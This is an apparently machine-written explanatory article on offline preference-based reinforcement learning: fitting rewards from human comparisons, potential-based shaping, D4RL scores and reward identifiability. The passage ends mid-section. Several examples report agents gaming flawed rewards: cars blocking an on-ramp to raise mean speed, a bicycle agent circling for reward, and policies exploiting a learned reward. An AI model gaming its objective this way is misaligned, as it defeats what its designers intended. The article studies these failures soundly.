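# Shaping rewards from graded human preferences in offline reinforcement learning, and how much feedback it takes

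## Learning from a fixed dataset and from human comparisons

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a program that controls a robot or plays a game, learns to collect as much reward as it can. Reward is a number for each step of behaviour, and somebody has to decide what earns it. Some tasks, such as cleaning a table, have no built-in score like an arcade game's. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that a simple hand-written reward for such a task often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. They instead show people recordings of behaviour, ask which they prefer, and fit a reward function to the answers, an approach called preference-based reinforcement learning. It is one root of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Kaufmann, Weng and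 colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, define as learning from people's judgements instead of from an engineered reward function.

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset of recorded behaviour, without making new trials in the world. When it also learns from human comparisons, it has many recordings without rewards and a limited number of human answers about short pieces of them. Those answers may supply the entire reward or correct an existing one. Correcting an existing reward is one kind of reward shaping, which means changing the reward an agent trains on so that it learns the wanted behaviour more easily.

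### A robot in a maze

Take a small robot in a maze. Its state is where it stands and how fast it is moving. An action is a push in some direction, and the policy is the rule, possibly a random one, that picks an action in each state. Suppose the reward is 1 on the step that reaches the exit, where the run ends, and 0 on every other step. A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions in one run. Its return is the sum of the rewards along it, with later rewards weighted down by a discount $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

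$$\text{return} = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a robot that gets out on its fifth step earns $0.9^4$, about 0.66, and one that gets out on its tenth earns $0.9^9$, about 0.39. The reward at the exit is the same in both runs, but the discount makes the shorter route better. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses the textbook definition of the agent's task, which is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

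Many methods find that policy using a value function $Q(s,a)$, which is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. With an exact $Q$, the robot could take the action with the highest value in every state.

### Learning without new trials

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent acts with its current policy, records what happens, improves the policy and acts again. Levine and colleagues note that a half-trained policy is dangerous in medicine or on the road, and that trials are expensive in robotics. Offline learning instead starts from existing recordings of transitions, each made up of a state, an action, the next state and normally a reward. Whatever produced the recordings is called the behaviour policy, whether it was a person, an older controller or a mixture of both.

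The easiest way to use such recordings is to imitate them. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that imitation often cannot surpass the behaviour it copies, so imitating mediocre recordings often gives mediocre results. To do better, the agent must choose actions that differ from the recorded ones and estimate their results without trying them.

Here the usual algorithms go wrong. Q-learning, the classic method, updates the value of a recorded step towards the reward on that step plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state:

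$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Suppose that at some junction the recordings only show the robot turning left or right, with values of 0.5 and 0.6. Driving straight on would hit a wall. The network that represents $Q$ still outputs a value for driving straight on, and since no data constrain that value, it might be 0.9. The maximum over actions selects it, so the step before the junction gets a value of 0.81 instead of 0.54. The error carries back to earlier steps, and the policy learns to head for the wall. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) describes the general pattern. Training pushes the policy to maximise the estimated values, which biases it towards unrecorded actions whose estimates happen to be too high. An agent with access to the maze would hit the wall once and correct the estimate, but an offline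 agent can't try the action.

Mistakes can also compound once the policy runs, because a small one takes the robot to a place the recordings do not cover, where it makes more. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with a favourable case in which every recorded state is labelled with the best action. If the trained policy errs on a fraction $\epsilon$ of the recorded states, the best available bound on its expected number of mistakes over $H$ steps grows with $H^2\epsilon$, but only with $H\epsilon$ if the learner can visit new states and get labels there. For a run of 100 steps and an error rate of one per cent, those terms are 100 and 1. These are worst-case limits, so a real policy may do far better, but the gap gives an idea of how much the lack of new trials can hurt performance.

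The common answer is pessimism, which means assigning low value to whatever the data do not support so that the policy avoids it. Conservative Q-learning, from Kumar and colleagues, adds a penalty that lowers the estimated values of actions the new policy favours and raises those of recorded actions. If the penalty is large enough, the policy's estimated value stays below its true value with high probability. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) reaches a similar end with a method that never evaluates an unrecorded action. The method estimates how good the better recorded actions are in each state, then imitates the recordings with more weight on those actions.

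Caution of this kind can't make up for missing data. Levine and colleagues observe that if no recording passes through the high-reward parts of the maze, the agent may have no way to discover them. Coverage is how well the recorded data include the states and actions that a good policy would visit. It doesn't require a complete example of the wanted behaviour, though. If one trajectory runs from A to B and another from B to C, an offline method can join them into a route from A to C, which researchers call stitching.

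Both algorithms also use the reward on each recorded step as is. Their safeguards apply to actions missing from the data, so an error in a recorded reward passes directly into the values. This matters a good deal when the reward is itself an estimate.

### From comparisons to a learned reward

*In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard two-stage procedure. First, a reward model is trained on human preferences and used to label a dataset that has no rewards. An offline algorithm then learns a policy from the labelled data.

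In the first stage, a program cuts the recorded trajectories into segments, which are short stretches of states and actions. Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds. The program shows a person two segments, and the person judges which is better. It can draw the pairs at random or, as in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023), choose pairs on which several differently initialised reward networks disagree. The program stores each answer, called a comparison or preference label, as a number $\mu$, which is 1 if the person preferred the first segment, 0 if they preferred the second, and ½ if they called it a tie. Christiano and colleagues left out pairs that the person could not compare.

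Next the program fits a reward function to these answers. A neural network takes a state and an action and outputs a number, and the sum of its outputs over a segment is that segment's predicted return, $R$. The sum usually has no discount, as if the person did not care when in the clip the good part came. To connect returns with answers, researchers mostly assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers segment A to segment B is a logistic function of the difference in total reward:

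$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}$$

Chess ratings work in much the same way, with the difference between two players' Elo points giving the chance that one beats the other. Training then adjusts the network to make the recorded answers as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the cross-entropy loss, summed over all comparisons:

$$\text{loss} = -\big[\mu \ln P(A \succ B) + (1-\mu)\ln P(B \succ A)\big]$$

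Suppose the network predicts a return of 3 for segment A and 2 for segment B. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that a person prefers A is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 0.73. If the person chooses A, the loss on this comparison is $-\ln 0.73 = 0.31$, and training widens the gap between the two predicted returns a little. If the person chooses B, the loss is $-\ln 0.27 = 1.31$, and training narrows the gap. The gradient of the loss with respect to the gap is nearly three times as large when the person chooses B (0.73 against 0.27 in magnitude), because that answer contradicts the prediction.

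This fit does not determine the zero point of the reward. If two segments are equally long, adding 5 to the reward of every step changes neither the difference between their returns nor the loss. Christiano and colleagues therefore shifted and rescaled the learned reward to a mean of zero and a constant spread before training on it. The size of the differences does affect the fit, because it reflects how consistent people's answers are. With returns of 6 and 4 instead of 3 and 2, the predicted chance that a person prefers the segment with the higher return rises from 0.73 to 0.88. The model also implies that people almost never err when the difference is large enough. Because people do make mistakes on easy comparisons, Christiano and colleagues assumed that one answer in ten is a coin flip, which limits the predicted chance to at most 0.95.

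The program uses the fitted network to predict a reward for every transition in the dataset, most of which no person has looked at. Five hundred comparisons between segments of 50 steps cover at most 50,000 steps, so in a dataset of a million steps the network has to generalise to at least 95 per cent of them. The function the network computes is the learned reward, as opposed to the true reward, which expresses what is actually wanted. In the second stage, an offline algorithm such as implicit or conservative Q-learning trains on the labelled dataset, using the learned rewards as if they were the true ones.

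Christiano and colleagues trained their policy online, with three processes running at the same time. The policy acted in a simulator and improved against the current learned reward, people compared clips of its recent behavior, and the reward network kept training on their answers. They report that gathering feedback during training stopped the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. A policy that had found a silly way to score well would soon appear in the clips, and people would mark it down.

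Shin, Brown and Dragan moved both steps offline in a 2021 workshop paper, *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning*, which the 2023 article extends. They observed that a person can compare two segments replayed from a robot's old recordings, so nobody has to stage new behaviour for the person to judge. In their best-known example, the recordings show a simulated robot travelling between random points in a small grid maze. From a small number of comparisons and no further trials, the robot learned to circle the maze counter-clockwise indefinitely, although no segment in the data contains a full circuit. However, people can no longer correct the learned reward by judging fresh clips, so if the policy exploits a flaw in that reward, no one sees it do so until training is over.

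### The D4RL benchmarks

Most experiments in this field use *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a collection of tasks built for offline learning. Each task pairs a fixed dataset, typically of about a million steps, with a simulator for testing the finished policy. In Maze2D, a ball must reach a goal, but the recorded trips go to random places, so a good policy has to stitch together parts of different trips. AntMaze replaces the ball with a four-legged robot and gives a reward only at the goal. In three locomotion tasks, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, a simulated body has to move. Other tasks involve a robot hand, a kitchen, traffic and driving.

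The locomotion datasets have standard names. "Random" data come from an untrained policy, and "medium" data come from a policy whose training was stopped early. "Medium-replay" contains everything recorded while training a policy to the medium level, and "medium-expert" contains equal amounts of expert and weaker behaviour.

Raw returns differ wildly from task to task, so Fu and colleagues put them on a common scale:

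$$\text{normalised score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{return} - \text{random return}}{\text{expert return} - \text{random return}}$$

A score of 0 matches an agent that acts at random, and 100 matches an expert. The score uses the average undiscounted return. For HalfCheetah, *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which still uses this score, gives reference returns of −280 for the random agent and 12,135 for the expert, so a policy that earns 6,000 scores about 51. The expert reference is a trained agent for locomotion, the hand-designed controller that collected the data for Maze2D, and an estimate of the best possible score for AntMaze. A policy can therefore score above 100, and equal scores in different domains don't represent equal achievement.

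D4RL datasets include the true reward, so anyone studying preferences has to hide it from the learner. The true reward can still be used to evaluate the final policy and to generate scripted labels, where a program compares the true returns of two segments and marks the one with the higher return as preferred. Scripted labels are free and, in the simplest version, contain no mistakes, so results based on them are probably better than results with people would be. The tasks should also be chosen carefully, because Shin and colleagues found that on many of them a constant reward does about as well as the true one.

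### Two senses of "scaled" feedback

The word "scaling" in the title of Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), *Offline reward shaping with scaling human preference feedback for deep reinforcement learning*, has two possible meanings in this field. One is that people give their feedback on a scale. A graded preference of this kind records how strongly a person prefers one segment to another, whereas a plain comparison records only which one they prefer. Cao, Wong and Lin (2020) use the word this way in *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where they propose a "human preference scaling model" that lets a person enter any value from 0 to 1. Such answers are still uncommon. Choi, Jung and colleagues say in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* that existing methods often overlook the relative strength of a preference.

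The other meaning is quantity, as in scaling up. People are slower than simulators, and *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states that learning an adequate reward function may take thousands of human queries. To address the same shortage of feedback, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LEASE*, generate additional pairs with a learned model of the environment and use the reward model to label them.

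More comparisons average out careless answers and can cover more of the dataset. Graded answers might reduce the number of comparisons needed, because each can carry more information. A choice between two segments conveys at most one bit, while a five-point answer could in principle convey up to 2.3. The benefit depends on how consistently people use the five points and how long they take to answer. The contractors who worked for Christiano and colleagues answered a typical query in three to five seconds. At that rate, 700 plain comparisons would take between 35 minutes and an hour. If grading doubled the time per answer, it would save time only if it cut the number of answers by more than half.

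## Replacing a reward, adding to it, and adding a potential

A learned reward $\hat r$ can enter offline training in three ways. One is replacement, in which the agent trains on $\hat r$ alone. The standard two-stage procedure works like this, because its dataset has no other reward. Another is weighted addition. Here the dataset already has a reward $R$, perhaps one that an engineer wrote by hand, and the agent trains on $R + \lambda \hat r$, where the weight $\lambda$ sets how much the learned reward counts. The last is potential-based shaping. People's answers supply a score $\Phi(s)$ for each state, known as its potential, and the agent trains on the existing reward plus the discounted change in that score:

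$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows $s$.

Researchers use the word "shaping" for replacing a reward, adding to it, and adding a potential. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, uses it only for adding rewards to an existing task reward, and treats replacement as a related technique. Najar and Chetouani (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice*, use it for any mechanism that brings a person's advice into the learning process. Papers on offline preference learning often use it for replacement. Readers may therefore want to check whether a paper on "reward shaping" keeps an original reward, because the best-known guarantee about shaping applies only to potentials added to one.

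### How an added reward can change the best policy

Suppose a robot can take either of two routes. Route A has a true return of 10 and a learned bonus of 1, while route B has a true return of 8 and a bonus of 3. An agent that trains on $R + \lambda\hat r$ compares $10 + \lambda$ with $8 + 3\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.5$ the totals are 10.5 and 9.5, so A scores higher, but with $\lambda = 2$ they are 12 and 14, so B does. The optimal route changes from A to B once $\lambda$ exceeds 1, which is A's lead in true return divided by B's lead in bonus.

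If 10 and 8 reflect what people want, the flip is harmful. But if they come from a hand-written reward that doesn't account for route A scraping paint off the wall, the flip may be the correction the comparisons were meant to supply.

The threshold also depends on the scale of $\hat r$. Doubling every learned reward lowers the threshold from 1 to 0.5, so a weight of 1 is hard to interpret without knowing how widely both rewards vary.

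An added reward can also create a loop that earns more than completing the task. In a 1998 experiment by Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, an agent learning to ride a bicycle earned a reward for driving towards the goal but no penalty for driving away from it. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Klassen (2016), in the course slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to four places in a row with the goal after the last one. Each move between places gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If each move between places towards the goal also earns a bonus of 3, a move forward gives 2 in total and a move back gives −1, so each trip forward and back earns 1. Without discounting, the agent can always earn more by making another such trip before finishing.

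### Why a potential leaves the best policy alone

The bonus in the bicycle example goes wrong because the rider keeps it after turning back. Suppose the four places instead have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A move forward still earns 2, but a move back now loses 4, so the round trip loses 2 overall, as it did without the bonus.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this works in general. If the added reward has the form $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, every policy that is optimal with it is also optimal without it, and the other way round. The potential can be any function of the state, however foolish. To see why, add up the shaping rewards over a run of three steps, with the usual discounting:

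$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + [\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)] + [\gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \gamma^2\Phi(s_2)]$$

Every state between the first and the last appears twice, with opposite signs, and cancels. Sums of this kind are called telescoping. Over $T$ steps the result is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The term $\Phi(s_0)$ is the same for every policy, because the agent hasn't made a choice yet. The term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero as the run goes on, if $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$, so their ranking doesn't change.

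The argument works from any starting state, so the shaped values are $Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. The subtracted amount doesn't depend on the action, so the best action in each state remains the best. Klassen adds that the identity holds for every policy, not only the optimal one, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal too.

Routes A and B start in the same place, end at the same exit, and have returns of 10 and 8. If the potential is 4 at the start and zero at the exit, adding it lowers the returns to 6 and 4. Multiplying the potential by 100 lowers them to −390 and −392 instead. Route A remains better at any scale because both returns change by the same amount.

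Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward can make a suboptimal policy look best in some environment. As Bahrpeyma explains, such rewards can still be harmless in some tasks. For example, the bonus on routes A and B isn't a difference of potentials, but it is harmless as long as $\lambda$ stays below 1. Confirming this requires knowing the true returns.

### Where runs end, and other conditions

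The proof needs extra care when a run stops after a limited number of steps, because the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ remains. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) points out that the agent can influence this term by choosing where to finish. Suppose routes A and B led to different exits, with potentials of 0 and 3, and there were no discounting. Apart from the shared $-\Phi(s_0)$, shaping would change their returns from 10 and 8 to 10 and 11, ranking B above A.

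The standard remedy is to give every terminal state a potential of zero, so that the final step cancels any remaining potential. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) applies the same rule to runs cut off by a time limit. A learned potential won't be zero at these endpoints by itself, so the programmer has to set it to zero there.

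Even adding a constant to the reward can change the best policy. Müller and Kudenko show that adding $c$ on every step is equivalent to using the same potential, $c/(\gamma - 1)$, in every state. This is harmless in a task that never ends, but the maze ends at the exit, where the potential would need to be zero. With $\gamma = 0.9$, adding 0.2 to every step makes wandering forever worth 2 and leaving on the fifth step worth only 1.48, so the best policy is to stay inside. Comparisons between segments of equal length cannot determine this constant, so a replacement reward can contain the error even if people answer every question correctly.

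The other conditions are easier to meet. The $\gamma$ in the shaping term must be the agent's own discount factor, as *Learning to Run with Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Demonstrations from Video Data* (2020) notes. The theorem also requires a potential that depends only on the state, whereas the usual reward network scores a state and an action together. An earlier method for turning arbitrary rewards into potentials let the potential depend on the action and the time, and *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that this method can change the optimal policy.

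The potential should stay fixed, or at least change consistently. Bahrpeyma warns that, with stored data, the terms no longer cancel if a program updates $\Phi(s')$ but keeps the old $\Phi(s)$. Offline learning can easily avoid this by fitting the potential first and then labelling the whole dataset with it once.

### What a potential can still do without exploration

Potentials are popular mainly because they guide exploration. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) summarises gridworld experiments by Ng and colleagues in which a potential based on the optimal value function helped an agent learn faster how to reach a series of goals. An offline agent doesn't explore, so it isn't obvious that a potential would help it.

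For the simplest kind of learner, which stores $Q$ as a table with one entry per state and action, the answer is discouraging. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares two Q-learning agents. One starts from a table $Q_0$ and receives shaping rewards. The other starts from $Q_0 + \Phi$ and receives none. On each step, the shaped agent corrects its entry in proportion to the error

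$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

In the unshaped agent, the entries inside the maximum include $\Phi(s')$, and the current entry includes $\Phi(s)$. Since $\Phi(s')$ is the same for every action, it can move outside the maximum, and the two errors are equal. As long as both agents process the same transitions in the same order, their tables differ by $\Phi(s)$, so they prefer the same actions. Adding a potential therefore has the same effect as choosing different starting values.

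Offline, both agents can easily learn from the same transitions. Repeated passes over the data gradually remove the effect of the starting values for recorded actions, but unrecorded actions are never updated and keep theirs. At the junction, for example, the recordings show only left turns, worth 0.5, and right turns, worth 0.6. A shaped agent that starts from a table of zeros learns these values minus the junction's potential. If the potential is 0.2, they become 0.3 and 0.4, and the agent turns right. If it is 0.9, they become −0.4 and −0.3, and driving straight on looks best because its value is still zero.

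So an optimistic potential can send an offline agent into the wall even though it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The theorem is about the best policy in the environment, and an algorithm with data from only part of that environment may not find that policy. Pessimistic methods and implicit Q-learning guard against this kind of mistake.

Two benefits may remain, and the more plausible one is a denser signal. When the only reward is at the exit, Q-learning has to pass it back through a long chain of estimates. Suppose the potential equals the optimal value function, so that a state ten steps from the exit has a potential of $0.9^9$, or 0.39. A step towards the exit then earns a shaping reward of exactly zero, and a step away earns −0.07, so the agent can tell the better action from the immediate reward. *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (2019) argues that this help with credit assignment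 (working out which actions led to a later reward) is the true advantage of potentials and that earlier work undervalued it. The optimal value function isn't known before training, so a real potential is an approximation and helps only to the extent that it is accurate.

The other possible benefit is an easier function for the network to fit. With shaping, the network has to represent $Q - \Phi$ instead of $Q$, and if the potential already captures most of the difference between good and bad states, the remainder is small and fairly flat. Wiewiora suggested that potentials might help agents with a limited representation of the state, but left the analysis to others. Some evidence suggests that networks respond to potentials in ways the theory doesn't predict. In Müller and Kudenko's experiments, adding a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state improved learning, although it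 doesn't change which of those states the potential favours. However, their agents explored, and their explanation relies on this.

The closest offline evidence I would expect a sceptic to accept comes from a method that changes the discount as well.

 Geng, Pacchiano and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Offline RL by Blending Heuristics*, compute for each recorded state the discounted return $h$ that the trajectory went on to collect. They then relabel the dataset, using a blending weight $\beta$ between 0 and 1:

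$$\tilde r = r + \gamma\beta h(s') \qquad \tilde\gamma = \gamma(1-\beta)$$

The agent now relies less on its own estimate of the next state's value and more on what happened after it. The relabelling improved four offline algorithms, including conservative and implicit Q-learning, by 9 per cent on average over 27 datasets from D4RL and the robotics benchmark Meta-World, and by more than 50 per cent on some datasets.

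This method is a close relative of potential-based shaping. If $\beta$ is constant and $h$ depends only on the state, subtracting $h(s)$ from the agent's value function $\tilde Q$ gives $Q' = \tilde Q - h$, which satisfies

$$Q'(s,a) = r + \gamma h(s') - h(s) + \gamma(1-\beta)\max_{a'}Q'(s',a')$$

when the next state is certain. The added term is a potential with $\Phi = h$, but the agent's own discount is now smaller than the one in that term. The mismatch can change the best policy, and Geng and colleagues accept this bias in return for a shorter chain of estimates. They also found that cutting the discount without adding $h$ can hurt performance. Their results suggest that a potential is useful offline when it makes up for a shorter horizon, but they don't show that a potential would help by itself.

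*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) derives potentials from recorded data and gives them to agents that then learn online, where faster exploration is still useful.

### Human feedback as a correction

Replacement and weighted addition change which policy is best, so they can have an effect without exploration. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses preferences to correct a flawed hand-written reward. In one of its tasks, a policy controls a fleet of autonomous cars on a highway. The written reward is the mean speed, and a policy that maximises it makes the cars block an on-ramp so other vehicles can't merge.

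Their method trains the agent on $R + g$, where $R$ is the written reward and $g$ is a correction computed by a neural network. It fits $g$ so that the sum $R + g$ predicts the preferences, which puts the correction on the same scale as $R$ and removes the need for a separate $\lambda$. When $R$ ranks two trajectories wrongly, the usual loss doesn't determine whether $g$ should raise the better one or lower the worse one. A penalty therefore keeps $g$ small on the preferred trajectory, so that the correction mostly lowers the other. Another penalty keeps $g$ small on pairs that $R$ already ranks correctly. Both penalties suit a reward whose main fault is to overvalue some bad behaviour, and they fade during training in case the reward has a different fault.

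Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on the highway, pandemic lockdowns, insulin dosing and a small gridworld, using a program to supply the preferences. After two rounds of correction, it outperformed every alternative on all but the highway task, where it matched a reward learned from scratch. Each average comes from only three training runs. An existing method also adds a learned correction, but it uses the usual loss and has no reference policy for comparison. It fell short even with many preferences.

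That reference policy is the obstacle to using the method offline. In each round, the program trains a policy on the current reward, runs it, and collects people's preferences between its behaviour and the reference policy's. A fixed dataset may not include a car blocking an on-ramp, in which case people cannot express a preference against that behaviour.

### Human-style feedback as a potential

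*Navigating Noisy Feedback* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2024) builds a potential from the answers of language models instead of people. The language model receives descriptions of two consecutive states and picks the one closer to completing the task. A network then learns a score for each state from these choices, using the Bradley–Terry model, and the agent's reward is the change in score from one state to the next.

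The purpose is to make unreliable answers produce weak rewards. If the language model gives the same answer nine times out of ten, the best-fitting scores for that pair differ by $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. The difference is 0.41 at six times out of ten, and zero if the answers split evenly. If the scores themselves were used as rewards, an agent could still earn a large reward in a state that the language model could not rank reliably.

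With strong language models such as GPT-4, the score differences usually trained better gridworld agents than the raw scores did. In one gridworld with a locked door, the weakest model ranked only 54 per cent of pairs correctly, and neither kind of reward worked. In a task with a hopping robot, the raw scores from weak models did better than the differences. When simulated answers were right 60 per cent of the time, asking about each pair ten times raised the average return from zero to almost the optimum. The simulated errors were random, so they averaged out. If a language model makes the same mistake every time, repeating the question doesn't correct it and makes the wrong score look more certain.

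Lin and colleagues' reward is a replacement reward that handles uncertainty well. They describe it as potential-based, but the invariance theorem doesn't cover it because the formula leaves out $\gamma$, most of the experiments subtract a penalty on each step, and there is no base reward. The last of these matters most. If the base reward $R$ is zero everywhere, all policies are equally good, and adding a true potential keeps them so, with a shaped return of $-\Phi(s_0)$ each. These agents can learn a task only because their reward departs from that form. Without discounting or penalties, it adds up to the score of the last state minus the score of the first, so it rewards the agent for finishing in a high-scoring state.

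Bahrpeyma also mentions *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), which uses models that process images and text to update a potential from preferences between whole trajectories.

### Choosing between safety and correction

The choice depends mostly on the reward already in the dataset. If there is none, the learned reward has to serve as the full reward, because a potential alone doesn't give the agent a task. If the dataset has a correct but sparse reward, such as 1 at the exit of a maze, a potential is the safest way to add human guidance. Even a badly wrong potential doesn't change which policy is best, although it can still mislead an offline algorithm about actions that the dataset doesn't contain.

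Adding a potential cannot correct a wrong reward, because it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Blocking the on-ramp gives the highest mean speed, so it stays optimal whatever potential is added. Correcting the reward means changing the optimum, and a learned reward that can do that can also replace a good optimum with a bad one. Weighted addition leaves some margin for error. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the learned bonus would have to favour route B by more than 4 points to overturn A's lead of 2. Replacement leaves no such margin, because the learned reward alone determines which route is better.

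## From comparisons of segments to a reward for each step

An offline algorithm needs a reward for every recorded step, but people judge whole segments. One comparison between two 50-step segments gives a single answer about 100 steps. Many sets of step rewards fit the same answers, and some lead to very different behaviour.

### What the answers leave open

Suppose every step in a maze has a true reward of −1 and there is no discounting, so the best policy takes the shortest way out. A 5-step route returns −5 and a 20-step route returns −20. If the learned reward is too high by a constant $c$ on every step, the returns become $-5 + 5c$ and $-20 + 20c$, and the longer route has the higher return whenever $c > 1$. With $c = 2$, for example, the returns are 5 and 20, and never leaving the maze is better still.

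Comparisons between equally long segments can't reveal that a constant has been added to every step's reward, because the constant cancels. The opposite error, subtracting a constant, is just as harmful when a run should continue. If a walking robot earns 1 for each step until it falls, subtracting 2 from every step makes falling immediately the best policy.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues encountered this problem in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), which used gridworlds where runs could end at different times. Without a correction, the standard model performed very badly there, whether the answers came from a script or from people. Adding a constant to the reward at each step is harmless when all runs from a given state last equally long, which may be one reason researchers often force every run to a fixed length.

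Another remedy is to pad runs that end early with extra steps whose reward is always zero. Suppose one 3-step segment reaches the exit on its first step and then has two padded steps, while the other has three real steps. Adding a constant $c$ to the reward for each real step raises the first segment's total by $c$ and the second's by $3c$. The constant now changes the predicted answer, so the comparisons can help determine it.

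A potential, by contrast, leaves the best policy unchanged but can change the predicted answers. In one 2-step clip from the maze, the robot goes from six steps away from the exit to four, and in another it goes from four to six. Both clips return −2, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts an even split. Adding a potential adds shaping rewards, which sum over a clip to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. If the potential is minus the number of steps to the exit, this sum is 2 for the first clip and −2 for the second. The returns become 0 and −4, and the model predicts that people choose the first clip 98 per cent of the time. The potential would leave the prediction unchanged only if it changed by the same amount over both clips.

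So comparisons can distinguish rewards that have the same optimal policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what unlimited answers would determine if people followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Comparisons among all possible segments determine the reward of every transition that can occur. Comparisons of whole runs from the usual starting states don't determine the rewards of unreachable transitions or any potential that is equal in all starting states, but neither matters for finding the best policy in the same environment.

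The theorem about segments doesn't contradict the problem with constants, because it allows comparisons between segments of any length. Even a single step can be compared with an empty segment, which would show directly how good that step is. The usual practice is to compare segments of equal length, and Skalse and colleagues leave such limits on length to future work.

Their result also relies on people making mistakes at exactly the rate the model predicts. Knox and colleagues give the example of choosing between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning a prize or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. Someone who never errs gives the same answers in both cases, ranking a win above the safe result and the safe result above a loss, so only the error rate could distinguish the two prizes. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person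 would wrongly prefer the safe result to a win once in about 60,000 answers if the prize is 11, and once in about 8,100 if it is 9. Measuring such low rates would take more answers than anyone collects. If all the rewards were a tenth as large, the error rates would be 25 and 29 per cent, and roughly a thousand answers might be enough. Scripted labels without mistakes contain none of this information, although they look like the cleanest data.

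### How a constant affects offline training

Adding a constant $c$ to every reward can affect learning even in a task that never ends, where it doesn't change the best policy. It shifts every optimal value by $c/(1-\gamma)$, but the network that represents $Q$ usually still starts near zero. Sun, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, extend Wiewiora's result about initial values from tabular learning to neural networks. Adding a positive constant is equivalent to starting the network with lower values.

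Suppose the task at the maze junction continues forever with $\gamma = 0.9$, and the agent's estimate for driving straight on into the wall stays near zero. Adding 0.1 to every reward raises the values of the recorded left and right turns from 0.5 and 0.6 to 1.5 and 1.6, so the agent avoids the wall. Subtracting 0.1 lowers them to −0.5 and −0.4, so the agent drives into the wall, as it does with an optimistic potential. In practice the effect is less clear-cut, because a real network also generalises from recorded actions to unrecorded ones.

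Sun and colleagues tested adding a constant to the reward with conservative Q-learning and with BCQ, an offline algorithm that keeps the policy close to the recorded actions. Over ten runs per setting, positive constants improved performance and negative ones reduced it. Some of their data come from Hopper, where a fall ends the run, so a positive constant also rewards the robot for staying upright. The gain may therefore not come only from pessimism. They have no theory for choosing the constant, and comparisons of equal-length segments can't determine it. Recentring a learned reward on zero, as Christiano and colleagues did, also shifts it by a constant, so it affects how cautious an offline agent is.

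### Summed reward or regret

The Bradley–Terry model, as researchers normally use it, assumes that people compare total rewards. For the two maze clips it predicts an even split, although most people would surely prefer the robot that heads for the exit. Knox and colleagues propose that people instead judge regret, which is how far each step falls short of the best available action:

$$\text{regret}(s,a) = V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a)$$

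Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ and behaving optimally afterwards, and $V^*(s)$ is the value of the best action in state $s$. A segment's regret is the sum over its steps, and the chance that a person prefers segment A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{regret}_B - \text{regret}_A)}}$$

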